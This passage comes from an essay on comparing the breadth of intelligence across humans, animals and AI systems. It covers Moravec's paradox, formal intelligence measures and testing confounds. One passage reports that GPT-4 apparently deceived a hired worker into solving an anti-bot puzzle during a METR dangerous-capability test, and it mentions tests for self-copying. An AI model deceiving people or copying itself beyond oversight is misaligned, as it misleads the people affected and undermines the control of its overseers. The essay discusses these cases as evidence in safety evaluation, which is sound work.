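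Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. GPT-4 scored best of the eight, at 0.569, for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It scored worst, at 0.379, for users who demanded 99% confidence, but the best model for those users scored only 0.392. That gap is tiny, and the users' beliefs came from a program that imitated the survey answers. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about real users, although the calculus example shows that it can happen.

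### Newer models and newer users

Models have improved a lot since those experiments, and in some respects their difficulties are now more like ours. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models with children on six cognitive tasks, reports that the same tasks tended to be difficult for humans and models, and that the agreement was closer for larger and better models. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, 76.3% of the tasks expected to take a person over two hours were also hard for AI agents, but only 11.1% of those expected to take under half an hour were easy for them.

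How hard a puzzle is for people seems to be a useful guide to how hard it is for a model within one kind of puzzle, but not across different kinds. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how long people took on solved puzzles with how much reasoning text models produced. Within one family of puzzles, such as mazes, those that took people longer also tended to take models more text. Across all the families, the correlation was negative. Arithmetic took people the most time and every model the least text, while mazes took the models the most text. If a model solves a hard maze, it is therefore reasonable to expect it to solve an easier one, but the result is poor evidence about its arithmetic. This matters for judgements of breadth, which require inferences from one kind of task to another.

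Users' reactions to AI errors may also be changing. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams, with errors planted in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error in ten diagrams and 21 cents after seeing five. It made little difference whether the errors were in simple or complex diagrams. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

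Errors on easy tasks lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard tasks did. People who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after seeing many easy-task errors. Perhaps the other participants already knew that AI systems can fail at simple things. But participants saw a summary of the results, and the errors followed an obvious pattern, so the experiment may only show that people can cope with strange errors once they know where to expect them.

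### Moravec's paradox and the board games

Researchers noticed decades ago that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The psychologist Steven Pinker later summarized it as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard" (quoted in Dreyfuss and Raux).

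One explanation is that evolution has had far longer to refine sight and movement than algebra. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) treats a task as probably optimised by evolution if people differ little in their ability to do it. It also considers whether machines have enough data to learn the task and whether people can explain how they do it. Skills that nearly everyone has and uses without effort don't feel like achievements, so people tend to leave them out when they list what a mind can do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a related claim that we cannot see our own blind spots.

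Recent AI systems provide examples of this paradox. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of tasks such as counting regions in an image, three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5, already excellent at programming, scored 3.5%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks, from Stanford's AI Index for the same year. Newer models may do better, and the paradox has exceptions. Language models are now good at conversation, which is easy for people but was very hard for machines for decades. On most tasks in *CogToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other people's minds, models' accuracy roughly tracked how much human experts agreed, though the models did badly on some tasks where the experts almost always agreed.

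Board games led experts in the late 1950s to the opposite mistake of assuming that playing well requires general intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter repeated it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he speculated that programs able to beat everyone at chess "will not be exclusively chess players" and would have general intelligence. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though it could only play chess.

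Some observers then applied the same expectation to Go. In the summer of 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go, and the newspaper suggested that beating a champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol nineteen years later, in 2016, but it could only play Go.

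Hofstadter and the newspaper made the same inference as the participants who gave the AI system all the mathematics questions. A person who plays Go at that level has also learned to talk, plan a journey and read an opponent's face, so in people, skill at Go is a sign of many other abilities. These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts go wrong.

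### If behaviour were no evidence

When AlphaGo played an unexpected move against Lee, commentators called it genius. Researchers later found that superhuman Go programs had failed to grasp a basic feature of the game, and that opponents could exploit this failure. The philosopher Bruce Rushing cites both episodes in discussing the human tendency to see minds everywhere. Some critics of AI testing, including the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and the psychologist Gary Marcus, think this tendency makes a machine's behaviour an unreliable guide to its abilities.

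In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) draws from the arguments of Bender and Koller and of Marcus the rule that behaviour is not evidence of a general ability unless we have a theoretical reason to think that the system has or lacks that ability. The reason might be that the system has or lacks a feature that the ability is supposed to need. For Bender and Koller, this feature is a connection between words and the things they refer to, and for Marcus it is a certain kind of structured representation inside the system.

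Rushing turns the rule into four conditions on probabilities:

- taken alone, passing a test leaves the probability of the ability unchanged;
- if the system has the feature, passing raises that probability;
- if the system lacks the feature, failing lowers it;
- among systems that pass, knowing that one has the feature makes the ability more probable.

He proves that anyone who accepts all four must think the feature *more* probable after a failure than after a pass. Some invented numbers show why:

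| | Chance of the ability with the feature | Chance of the ability without it |
|---|---|---|
| After a pass | 80% | 20% |
| After a failure | 60% | 10% |

Passing makes the ability more probable in both columns. If the overall probability must still stay at 40% whatever the result, the chance that the system has the feature must be one in three after a pass (a third of 80 plus two thirds of 20 is 40) and 60% after a failure. Passing must therefore count against the feature to cancel out the evidence it provides for the ability. As Rushing says, a rubbish bin that didn't answer our questions would then seem more likely to connect words with things than it did before we asked.

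A defender might say instead that behaviour is only very weak evidence. Rushing replies that this usually leads to the same absurd result. If passing raises the probability in the example to 41% and failing lowers it to 39%, the feature still has a 35% chance after a pass and 58% after a failure. The alternative is to suppose that nearly everything would pass the test, which is hard to believe when the test is writing poems or solving mathematical problems.

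Rushing thinks the conclusion matters because safety testers rely on behaviour. The organisation METR, for example, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or copying themselves to other computers. If the rule were right, seeing a model do these things in a test would not be evidence of a dangerous ability until someone had found the relevant feature in the model. Rushing recommends asking what could have produced the behaviour and how plausible each explanation is. He also recommends being ready to revise theories of cognition when a system does something they didn't predict.

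There are two ways to resist the argument, but neither justifies much of the rule. Someone *certain* that language models lack the feature, and that the ability requires it, can consistently ignore every pass, but then no behaviour could ever change their mind. Or one could treat the rule as a discipline for people who know that they overreact, much as a judge tells jurors to disregard a remark. That is reasonable for casual impressions but less suitable for a controlled test, where we can ask how often a system without the ability would pass. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell did something like this with a well-known METR test in which GPT-4 reportedly deceived a hired worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. She objected that the testers had prompted it heavily at each stage. This offers another explanation for the result, which lowers the likelihood ratio of the evidence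 without assuming from the start that the ratio must be 1.

### Correcting a belief in advance

Yudkowsky describes nearly the opposite error, arguing that people relying on untutored intuition underestimate how much mental work different tasks share. Learning about the cerebellum raised our estimate of how much a ship captain's work has in common with a smith's, and further discoveries about the brain should raise it again. He concludes that since we can foresee this, we should raise our estimate now.

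The last step relies on the reflection principle, which Rushing also uses. Under this principle, our present confidence should equal the average of the confidence levels we might reach after seeing new evidence, weighted by their likelihood. Someone who is 50% confident today, but sure that tomorrow's evidence will leave them 70% confident, should already be 70% confident.

But reflection concerns the average, so a person can know which way their confidence will probably move without having any reason to change it now. Suppose someone is 60% confident and sees an 80% chance that new evidence will raise this to 65% and a 20% chance that it will lower it to 40%. The average is still 60%. So Yudkowsky needs to show that the likely discoveries of common work outweigh the less likely discoveries of separate work, and the cerebellum example doesn't show that.

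One past example also cannot establish whether the next discovery will reveal more in common. A formula from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of an outcome in the next case by adding one to the number of past cases with that outcome and dividing by the total number of cases plus two. With the cerebellum as the only case, the chance that the next discovery will reveal more in common is two thirds. Chess and Go are cases of the opposite outcome, since machines mastered them without the abilities people had expected to come with them, and including both lowers the chance to two fifths. Language models arguably support Yudkowsky's view, because programs trained mainly to continue text also learned to translate and write software. Adding them raises the chance to one half. These cases are not a random sample, so the estimates are rough, but they show how easily the answer changes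 with the choice of examples.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that superhuman Go did not require general intelligence. He could reply that his claim is about how people solve problems, and that a person may still use the same mental machinery to play Go and to plan a journey. This seems right, but it makes the claim less useful for predicting whether an AI with one skill is close to acquiring another.

The experiments don't show a consistent bias either. Participants in the survey by Vafa and colleagues usually saw no connection between two random questions, as Yudkowsky would expect. This is a mistake only if success on one question predicts success on the other. But the people who gave an AI system all the mathematics questions assumed too close a connection between them.

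### Which errors widen the gap

The same error can widen or narrow the perceived gap between two minds, depending on which is ahead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite tendencies: anthropomorphism, which is reading human traits into a system too readily, and what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, which is missing an ability because it doesn't take a recognisably human form. Where people are ahead, as they are of chimpanzees, anthropodenial widens the perceived gap and anthropomorphism narrows it. Giving too much weight to mistakes on easy tasks also widens a human lead, as does underestimating how much a machine's skills have in common. Giving too much weight to success at a hard task narrows the lead, and can make a narrow machine such as Deep Blue seem close to a person or even ahead. When we imagine a future AI that is already ahead of us,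 this last error widens the gap instead, because a few brilliant feats in science may suggest that the AI is superior at everything.

Overlooking the skills we use without effort, such as seeing, climbing and grasping, distorts comparisons with chimpanzees and with machines in opposite directions. It makes the human lead over chimpanzees look larger, because chimpanzees are very good at these skills, and the human lead over machines look smaller, because many of them have been hard to build into machines. Someone who reasons from the first gap to the second may therefore have exaggerated one and understated the other.

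## How breadth of ability can be defined and measured

Someone who compares two minds using a written list of tasks is less likely to overlook abilities such as seeing or climbing than someone who relies on an impression. But they still have to decide how much each task counts, and this task weighting can determine which mind ranks higher.

### Three agents and five tasks

Suppose three agents attempt five tasks and get scores between 0 and 1. In the last column of the table, tasks 1 and 2 have a weight of 0.3 each and the other three share the remaining 0.4 equally.

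| | Tasks 1 and 2 | Tasks 3, 4 and 5 | Average, equal weights | Average, extra weight on tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 each | 0.2 each | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.6 each | 0.6 each | 0.60 | 0.60 |

B beats A when the tasks count equally, which gives A's two strong tasks 40% of the weight. A beats B comfortably under the second weighting, which gives those tasks 60%. The lead changes at about 43%, so a small change to the equal weights is enough to reverse the ranking without any change in either agent's performance.

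Even with equal weights, the averages depend on how somebody has divided up the tasks. If task 1 is chess, a tester could split it into openings and endgames. If A scores 0.9 on both, it now has three strong tasks out of six and an average of 0.55, which puts it ahead of B.

C does better than B on every task. This is called dominance, and it means that C ranks higher than B whatever the weights. C does not dominate A, because A does better on two of the tasks, and the second weighting puts A slightly ahead of C. Anyone who ranks A therefore has to defend a choice of weights.

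Dominance shows which agent is ahead but not by how much. C leads B by 0.1 under every weighting only because its margin is the same on each task. An agent that matched B on four tasks and scored 0.9 on the fifth would also dominate B, but its lead could range from almost nothing to almost 0.4, depending on the fifth task's weight.

These averages also mix breadth with level of skill. To measure breadth alone, we might count the tasks each agent does well enough to pass. With a pass mark of 0.4, B and C pass all five tasks and A passes two. At 0.55, C still passes all five but B passes none. At 0.8, A is the broadest because only A passes any.

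### Every environment a computer could describe

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) tried to avoid choosing a list of tasks by including all of them. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They defined an environment as anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, which covers chess, a maze or an exam. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, it is best to guess one head every time, but a clever player will notice if they are biased and change the guess.

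Their measure is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out a total reward above 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
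- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An agent that earned the full reward in a 20-bit environment and nothing anywhere else would score about one millionth, while an agent that earned half the reward in a 3-bit environment would score one sixteenth from that alone.

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner, and the formula sensibly gives the learner the higher score. The learner keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit basic patterns in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue misses even trivial ones. Chess also has little weight in the formula because it is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter are less sure how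 people would score. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might outscore us.

The set contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that since we consider 10 the intelligent answer, a measure of intelligence should on average reward agents for preferring simple explanations.

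*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across a wide range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. A preference for simple explanations helps an agent guess what sort of environment it is in, but that doesn't seem to justify giving success in simple environments more weight when we judge how much the agent can do. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. An ability useful only in very complex environments would hardly affect the score.

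The measure is also hard to use because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that a computer can only approach the true score in the limit, so building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. Switching machines changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Because complexity is an exponent in the formula, a difference of only 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching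 machines could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed how much the choice of weights can affect an agent's score. It describes an environment in which the agent's first action brings either the maximum reward forever or no reward forever. Leike and Hutter give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action then scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do.

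Leike and Hutter use similar methods to show that, for some reference machines, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the test, but it can score close to zero when the test uses a different one. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that we should regard the ones in their main proofs as unnatural. Their result is therefore not evidence that two sensible machines would disagree about people and chimpanzees. But the formula doesn't exclude contrived machines, and nobody has found a satisfactory rule that does. Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how short a program they need to simulate one another, but the calculation never converges on an answer. Another idea is to allow only machines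 that have a short translation to some accepted machine, but we would then need a reason to accept that one. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid arbitrary weights, but their measure still requires a judgement about which machine is natural.

The same paper shows that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. A person and a fruit fly, for example, will at some point respond differently to the same events. Some environment reproduces exactly those events, then rewards the fly's response forever and gives nothing for any other, so the person loses to the fly in that environment. A claim that one agent dominates another only makes sense for a more limited set of tasks, and whoever makes the claim should say which set.

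### No Free Lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which people often cite against the idea of general intelligence. They proved that any two methods of solving problems perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem weighted equally.

Suppose a light flashes three times, each time red or green, and you must predict the third flash after seeing the first two. There are eight possible sequences, and whatever the first two colours are, one sequence continues with red and one with green. Every prediction rule, including "predict the same colour as last time" and "predict the other colour", is therefore right in four of the eight cases.

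Now suppose that the light never changes colour twice in a row. This excludes red-green-red and green-red-green and leaves six sequences. "Same colour as last time" is right in four of them, and "the other colour" in only two. The first rule is better because it is based on an assumption that is true of this light.

The real world has a lot of this kind of structure. As Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, and its problems are far from an even sample of all conceivable problems. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure either, because their weights are unequal. They gave this answer to Bruce Edmonds, who had argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible.

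The theorem means that no learner is better than another at every conceivable problem, because a good learner makes assumptions and loses its advantage where they are false. People can still be better learners than chimpanzees at the problems either species is ever likely to meet.

### Capability and generality

An average score doesn't show whether an agent failed hard tasks or easy ones. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) begins with two imaginary agents that each attempt six tasks of four questions. Both average 0.625. The first answers at least one question correctly in every task, while the second gets every question wrong in two of them, so the first seems more general.

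Knowing how difficult the questions are changes how we interpret the two agents' results. The second agent answers the easy questions and fails the hard ones, so it has only reached the limit of its ability. The first has a gap in one subject area, which the tester had spread across all six tasks. It gets every question in that area wrong, whether easy or hard.

Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors therefore plot the share of tasks that an agent solves at each level of difficulty. The area under this curve is the agent's *capability*. Its *generality* depends on how closely the curve resembles a single step, with success on everything up to a certain difficulty and failure on everything beyond it. They first calculate the *spread*:

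spread = √(2M − capability²)

M is the area under the curve after multiplying its height at each point by the difficulty there. Generality is 1 divided by the spread. Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and that three agents have the same capability:

| | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
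| Solves only the tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

To avoid infinite values, the researchers also use a rescaled version, on which these agents would score 1, 0 and −1.

An agent that could do everything up to difficulty 2 would also have the maximum generality, but its capability would be only 2. An assistant that did a wide range of very simple things might be like this. Under this measure, then, a mind can be general without being very clever. Deep Blue, by contrast, was very good at chess but not general.

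If two agents both have maximum generality, the more capable one dominates the other. It solves everything the other solves, so no choice of weights can reverse their order. Rankings can be disputed when agents fail at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones.

The researchers applied the measure to people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs continued series of letters such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m). Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had very high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series based on such steps but failed simple series that followed other patterns. In another test, people, macaques and artificial neural networks identified objects in distorted images, and people had both the highest capability and the highest generality.

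Generality in this sense is not quite the same as breadth. Measuring it shows that an agent is narrow only if the test includes easy tasks of the kinds the agent can't do. A chess program tested only on chess problems, from easy to hard, might look almost perfectly general.

A more basic objection is that the results depend on how difficulty is measured, as the researchers' own data show. They compared 419 programs that sort irises into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. In one analysis, a flower counted as difficult if many of the ten flowers most like it belonged to other species. The most capable program was then a neural network, and the most general was a type of decision tree. A second analysis used the same flowers and the same answers from the programs, but counted a flower as difficult if a decision tree needed many steps to classify it. Two other programs then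 ranked highest for capability and generality.

Low generality may therefore mean that an agent is narrow or that the difficulty scale doesn't suit it. In another experiment, rats had to distinguish new scents from up to 72 they had already smelled. Most had low generality because their success depended little on the number of scents. The researchers took this as a reason to question whether the task measures a limited working memory, rather than as evidence that the rats were narrow. The same ambiguity would affect the version of ChatGPT that failed about a fifth of school mathematics questions at every level of human difficulty. Its curve would be nearly flat and its generality low, but a difficulty scale made for language models might give it a steep curve and high generality.

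Comparing minds across many kinds of task also requires deciding which maze is as hard as which sum. This is much like deciding how much mazes and sums should count. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors hope that future research can develop a universal measure of difficulty, based on the resources that a solution requires. For the letter series, they used a measure that combines the length of a program with its running time, and it predicted fairly well which series people would find hard.

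### Efficiency in learning new skills

All of these measures can be applied to an agent's current behavior, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. François Chollet thinks that measuring only current skill misses what intelligence is. He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a program that beat leading players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

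Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. In outline, each task contributes:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution the system started with, and experience is the amount of relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution the system must work out for itself, beyond what it started with and what the training examples required. A system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over all the tasks in the range.

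Suppose two learners reach full skill at a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 0.7, the first scores 2 and the second scores 0.5. A test given after training would show no difference between them.

Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a giant table of ready-made answers, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. But for Chollet, a program that only stores somebody else's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Which view is more useful depends on what we want to predict. We can predict how a system will do on familiar tasks from its present skills, however it got them, but to predict how it will cope with something nobody prepared it for, we need to know how well it learns.

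Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. But their objection concerns computing resources, while Chollet's concern is information. Legg and Hutter also note that their own measure rewards agents for learning quickly from data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

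Chollet's average also mixes breadth with speed, which makes it harder to compare breadth. Imagine ten tasks of equal value. A fast learner scores 2 on two of them and cannot learn the others, so its average is 0.4. A slow learner masters all ten but scores only 0.3 on each, for an average of 0.3. The fast learner is rated as more intelligent, though it can learn only a fifth as many tasks.

Chollet's definition weights each task by a subjective value, and he recommends a range of tasks that matter to humans. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he thinks a universal scale is impossible, because any measure of intelligence has to be relative to a range of tasks.

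### Are people general?

Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, and compares it with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the African savanna, yet people climb Everest, swim the Channel and play basketball. That range is remarkable, but the same body would be useless on Venus. He thinks the human mind is similar. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, perhaps because it resembles finding their way around. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can solve shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, but struggle in three and are effectively helpless in four.

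Yann LeCun and three co-authors go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), arguing that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They think people call it general because they define generality by what humans can do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

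LeCun had made similar claims before the paper appeared, and in December 2025 Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, which nobody claims for humans. Hassabis's claim is that the brain is general in the way that a Turing machine is, so that with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. (A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.)

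Goldfeder and his co-authors answer that people have limited time, memory and attention. Within those limits, we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, even if the brain is approximately equivalent to a Turing machine, which they doubt.

Both arguments seem to apply too widely. An old desktop computer with unlimited memory and time could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Equivalence to a Turing machine therefore can't be what makes people more general than other things. The sliver argument, in turn, applies to every finite system. There are about a million possible strings of 20 ones and zeros, so the number of rules that sort them into two groups is 2 to the power of about a million. Nearly all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody could learn except by memorising them. People could learn only a tiny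 fraction of the rules, and so could chimpanzees, fruit flies and any AI system anyone could build. If we counted all possible problems equally, as the No Free Lunch theorem does, we could not distinguish between any of these systems in generality.

The paper also uses the No Free Lunch theorem directly, to argue that no AI system could feasibly do everything computable. It restates the theorem as the claim that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a separate argument, since the theorem isn't about energy, and it works only if tasks have to compete for resources. Someone who learns arithmetic once, for example, can use it for accounts, cooking and navigation. The paper acknowledges that learning several tasks together can help when they share an underlying structure, though it can also do harm when they conflict.

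The example of Carlsen, like Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, concerns skill rather than breadth. It is relevant to breadth only if the pass mark is so high that playing chess worse than the best machine counts as being unable to play. The same pass mark should then apply to machines, and a chess program would fail at nearly everything except chess.

The two sides disagree less about human abilities than about the word "general". LeCun and his co-authors agree that people can learn a wide range of impressive things. They would replace the goal of general AI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They don't define what makes a task useful, so their proposal also needs a task weighting. Even if they are right that no human is general in an absolute sense, people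 could still be more general than chimpanzees.

### Could any single scale be the right one?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that all attempts to put minds on one scale fail for the same reason. To build such a scale, we would have to divide everything a mind can do into types of task, weight the types, measure performance on each and combine the results, perhaps with a formula that penalises serious incompetence at anything important. Every step involves choices with no definitive answer, so they expect every formula to have a plausible rival that gives a very different result.

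They argue that using humans as the standard does not help, because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. They ask why the standard shouldn't be apes, which presumably have some general intelligence too. If we entered a self-driving car in a chess tournament and concluded that it lacked general intelligence, we might be as unfair as a dolphin that faulted us for swimming poorly.

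This argument works well for agents A and B in the first example. B ranks above A with equal weights, but a slight change in the weights can reverse the order, and it is hard to see what would make one choice of weights correct. The argument also works for the *size* of any difference, since even C's lead over B would change if we rescaled the scores.

But it doesn't work for the order of B and C. If we judge each agent by its worst task, which is about as severe a penalty for incompetence as we could devise, C gets 0.6, B gets 0.5 and A gets 0.2. If we judge them by their best task, A comes first with 0.9 and C is still ahead of B. Any formula that gives credit for doing better on each task will rank C above B. There may always be another plausible model that gives a very different number, but not always one that changes the order.

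Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept something like this, since they call chess machines narrower than people. But people don't strictly dominate Deep Blue, which is better at chess, or chimpanzees, which are better at climbing. If only strict dominance could justify a ranking, we couldn't make even these easy comparisons.

A more useful test is how uneven the weights must be to reverse a ranking. Suppose a person scores 0.1 at chess and 0.5 at everything else, while Deep Blue scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else. Deep Blue comes out ahead only if chess has more than about 36% of the total weight. It is hard to imagine anyone giving chess that much weight in a measure of general intelligence, so ranking the person higher is nearly as safe as it would be under dominance. But raising the weight of two tasks out of five from 40% to 43% is enough to put B below A, so the ranking of B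 above A is hardly worth stating. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no exact line separates plausible weights from implausible ones, but we don't need one to accept a ranking that only the most extreme weights would reverse.

The result of this test depends on which tasks are on the list, and the test doesn't provide a way to choose them. If the list includes all computable environments, even a fruit fly isn't dominated. A list of things that people value will tend to favour people. We can still accept the comparison if those are the tasks we want to know about, but the result is then about those tasks and not about intelligence in the abstract.

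The comparison also depends on how the list divides abilities into tasks. Suppose one of C's scores of 0.6 is for language, averaged from 1.0 for translation and 0.2 for spelling, while B scores 0.5 on both. C dominates B if language is a single task, but not if spelling is listed separately. Broad headings are especially likely to hide such reversals when a system's strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern.

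## Testing very different minds fairly

Even when people agree on which tasks to compare and how much each one counts, a score can be low for reasons that have little to do with the ability they want to compare. A bird may fail a puzzle because it has no hands, or because it has just eaten. Psychologists who study animals use the term "contextual variables" for anything that affects the result other than the ability being tested.

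In a common test for pigeons, the bird sees a sample picture and two others, and gets grain if it pecks the one that matches. To succeed, it has to see the pictures clearly, want the grain, peck the picture it chooses and work out what the experimenter is rewarding. It also has to judge that two pictures match, which is the ability the experimenter cares about. A failure shows only that at least one of these five things was missing.

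How much a failure counts against the ability depends on the other four. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being in place, independently of the rest. A pigeon that can judge sameness then passes only 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and fails 76% of the time. If a pigeon that can't judge sameness fails 95% of the time, a failure moves someone from even odds to only 56% confidence that the ability is missing. If the experimenter can raise each of the four chances to 99%, an able pigeon fails just 4% of the time, and the same failure justifies 96% confidence. (All these figures are invented.)

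### Macphail's null hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail surveyed experiments on vertebrates for a 1982 book and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a difference in intellect between any two non-human species. Goldfish, pigeons, rats and monkeys got different scores, but he argued that perception, motivation or movement might explain the differences.

In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), Macphail considered three explanations for the lack of established differences in intelligence between species. He and others might have dismissed real differences by exaggerating the role of contextual variables, the comparisons might have made no sense because each species has learning mechanisms suited to its own way of life, or there might have been no differences to find. He preferred the third explanation and called it the null hypothesis, the statistical term for the assumption that two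 groups do not differ. Under this hypothesis, no species has a mechanism that another lacks (a qualitative difference) or uses a shared mechanism more efficiently (a quantitative one). Macphail made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to an inborn device for acquiring language.

Experiments on goldfish show why he distrusted failures. Rats that had been running down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed sharply when the reward fell to 16, and ran even more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16, as if disappointed. Goldfish that had been swimming for 40 worms did not slow down at all when the reward fell to 4. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman concluded that rats, unlike fish, form expectations.

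But rats don't always slow down either, as Macphail (1987) pointed out in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. Rats in a runway showed no such effect when a strong sugar solution was replaced with a weak one, though rats pressing a bar did. Rats about 24 days old reacted clearly to a cut in milk but only slightly to a cut in pellets. If the effect in rats depends on the type of reward and how the effect is measured, its absence in goldfish may only mean that nobody had found the right conditions.

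Bitterman himself later found better evidence that fish can form expectations, which he had defined as links between one stimulus and another. He had previously denied that fish could form them. He trained goldfish to nose a target that showed a line on a coloured background, for example a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. Some fish then learned to choose one colour over the other with no lines present, and finally had to choose between the lines. They learned faster if the correct line had originally appeared with the colour that later brought food, so they must have linked line and colour at the start.

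### Varying the conditions

An experimenter can't make conditions equal for two species. A goldfish can't be made exactly as hungry as a rat, for example, and a day without food affects them differently. Bitterman proposed testing each species under many conditions, a method he called systematic variation. If goldfish fail a task at every level of hunger, while rats pass it across a wide range, hunger probably doesn't explain the difference. The experimenter then varies the size of the reward, the brightness of the display and so on, until a difference in intellect is the only plausible explanation left.

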